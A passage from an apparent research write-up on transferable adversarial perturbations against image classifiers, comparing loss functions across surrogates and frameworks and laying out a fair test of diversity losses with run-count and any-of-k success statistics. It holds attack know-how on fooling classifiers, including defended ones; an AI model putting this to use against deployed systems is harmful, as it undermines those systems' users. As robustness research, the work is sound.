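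| Raise the least likely class | 57.3% | 70.5% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| Lower the original class relative to the clean output | 61.5% | 74.1% | 50.7% | 60.1% |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the cosine loss ranks first in the direct framework and fifth with a generator. The feature loss is 36 points behind the best loss in the direct framework but only 4 points behind with a generator. With VGG-19 and a generator, the feature loss is last again. Whether features seem a good place to attack therefore depends on both the surrogate and the framework, and testing only one combination could be misleading.

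Comparisons between the frameworks are also confounded, because the generator takes the image as input and can adapt its perturbation to it, while the direct method applies one pattern to every image. The training images can also matter. For the loss that raises another class above the original, the direct method's transfer from ResNet-50 fell from 57.0% to 44.3% when the training images came from COCO, another photograph collection, instead of ImageNet. For most losses the differences are small, and the comparison's overall conclusion is that COCO works about as well as ImageNet.

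### Designing a fair test

A fair test would use the same generator, training images, number of updates and budget throughout, and change only the loss that is under study. It would need these versions:

- no diversity loss
- no diversity loss, but a stronger reward for moving features away from those of the clean image
- pixel-level diversity
- feature-level diversity
- feature-level diversity with every channel normalised
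- attention-level diversity
- output-level diversity

Researchers should train with each diversity loss at several weights, because a single shared weight would favour whichever loss it suited. For each resulting set of perturbations, they would measure pixel diversity, feature diversity, the average pixel change and the classification loss on the surrogate. They could then compare the diversity losses at weights that produce equally diverse sets, to see whether the kind of diversity affects transfer. They would need to do this once with pixel diversity matched and once with feature diversity matched, because sets with equal pixel diversity can still differ in feature diversity. Comparing each loss at its own best weight would show which one an attacker should use.

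No model should have more than one job. One possible division is:

| Job | Possible models |
|---|---|
| Surrogate, one generator for each | ordinary ResNet-50, adversarially trained ResNet-50, ViT |
| Choosing weights and when to stop | DenseNet-121, PiT |
| Measuring feature diversity | Inception-v3, Visformer |
| Final test | VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, ConvNeXt, Swin, and several defended models |

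The test includes an adversarially trained surrogate because input diversity improved transfer from ordinary surrogates but reduced it from robust ones. Including ViT would test whether the results hold for a transformer, although the attention-level loss would have to be redefined for it, for example using patch features weighted by their gradients.

Repeated training runs are essential. If success rates vary between runs with standard deviation σ, the number of runs per loss needed to detect a true difference d is roughly

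n ≈ 2 · (2.8 · σ / d)²

The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. With σ = 2 points, detecting the 2.4-point average gain of features over pixels would take about 11 runs per loss. Detecting the 4.5-point gain of attention over features would take about 4, or slightly more with a small-sample correction. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error for a single success rate of 80% would be only 0.4 points.

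The test should report both mean success and any-of-k success. To make the latter less dependent on which k codes come up, one can generate m perturbations per image and count the number c that fool the target. The chance that a random choice of k includes at least one success is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 4 of 20 perturbations work on an image, five random tries succeed with probability 71.8%. Averaging this over the images gives any-of-5 success. The baseline for this measure would be k generators trained without a diversity loss from different random starting weights.

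### What each result would mean

| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| The pixel-level loss catches up once it has its own weight | The original ranking came from the scale of the distances |
| The ranking changes from one training run to another | The original ranking was largely chance |
| Rewarding distance from the clean features transfers equally well | Stronger disruption helps, not variety |
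| Normalised features do as well as attention maps | Equalising channels helps, not importance weighting |
| Feature diversity raises mean success at equal strength and equal pixel diversity | Variety in features itself improves transfer |
| Any-of-k success rises but mean success does not | Members succeed on different images without transferring better individually |
| Separately trained generators do as well with k tries | The diversity loss mainly saves the cost of training several generators |
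| The gain shrinks with more training images or a robust surrogate | The diversity loss works by reducing overfitting |

Several of these results could occur together. For example, a diversity loss might raise mean success by disrupting features more strongly and raise any-of-k success by making the members fail on different images.

If a feature-level diversity loss increased variety in the surrogate's features but not in those of the measuring networks, poor transfer would show that the surrogate's features were a poor measure of variety, but not that variety across many networks' features is useless. If the perturbations were also more varied on the measuring networks and still transferred no better, that would be much stronger evidence that such variety does not help transfer.
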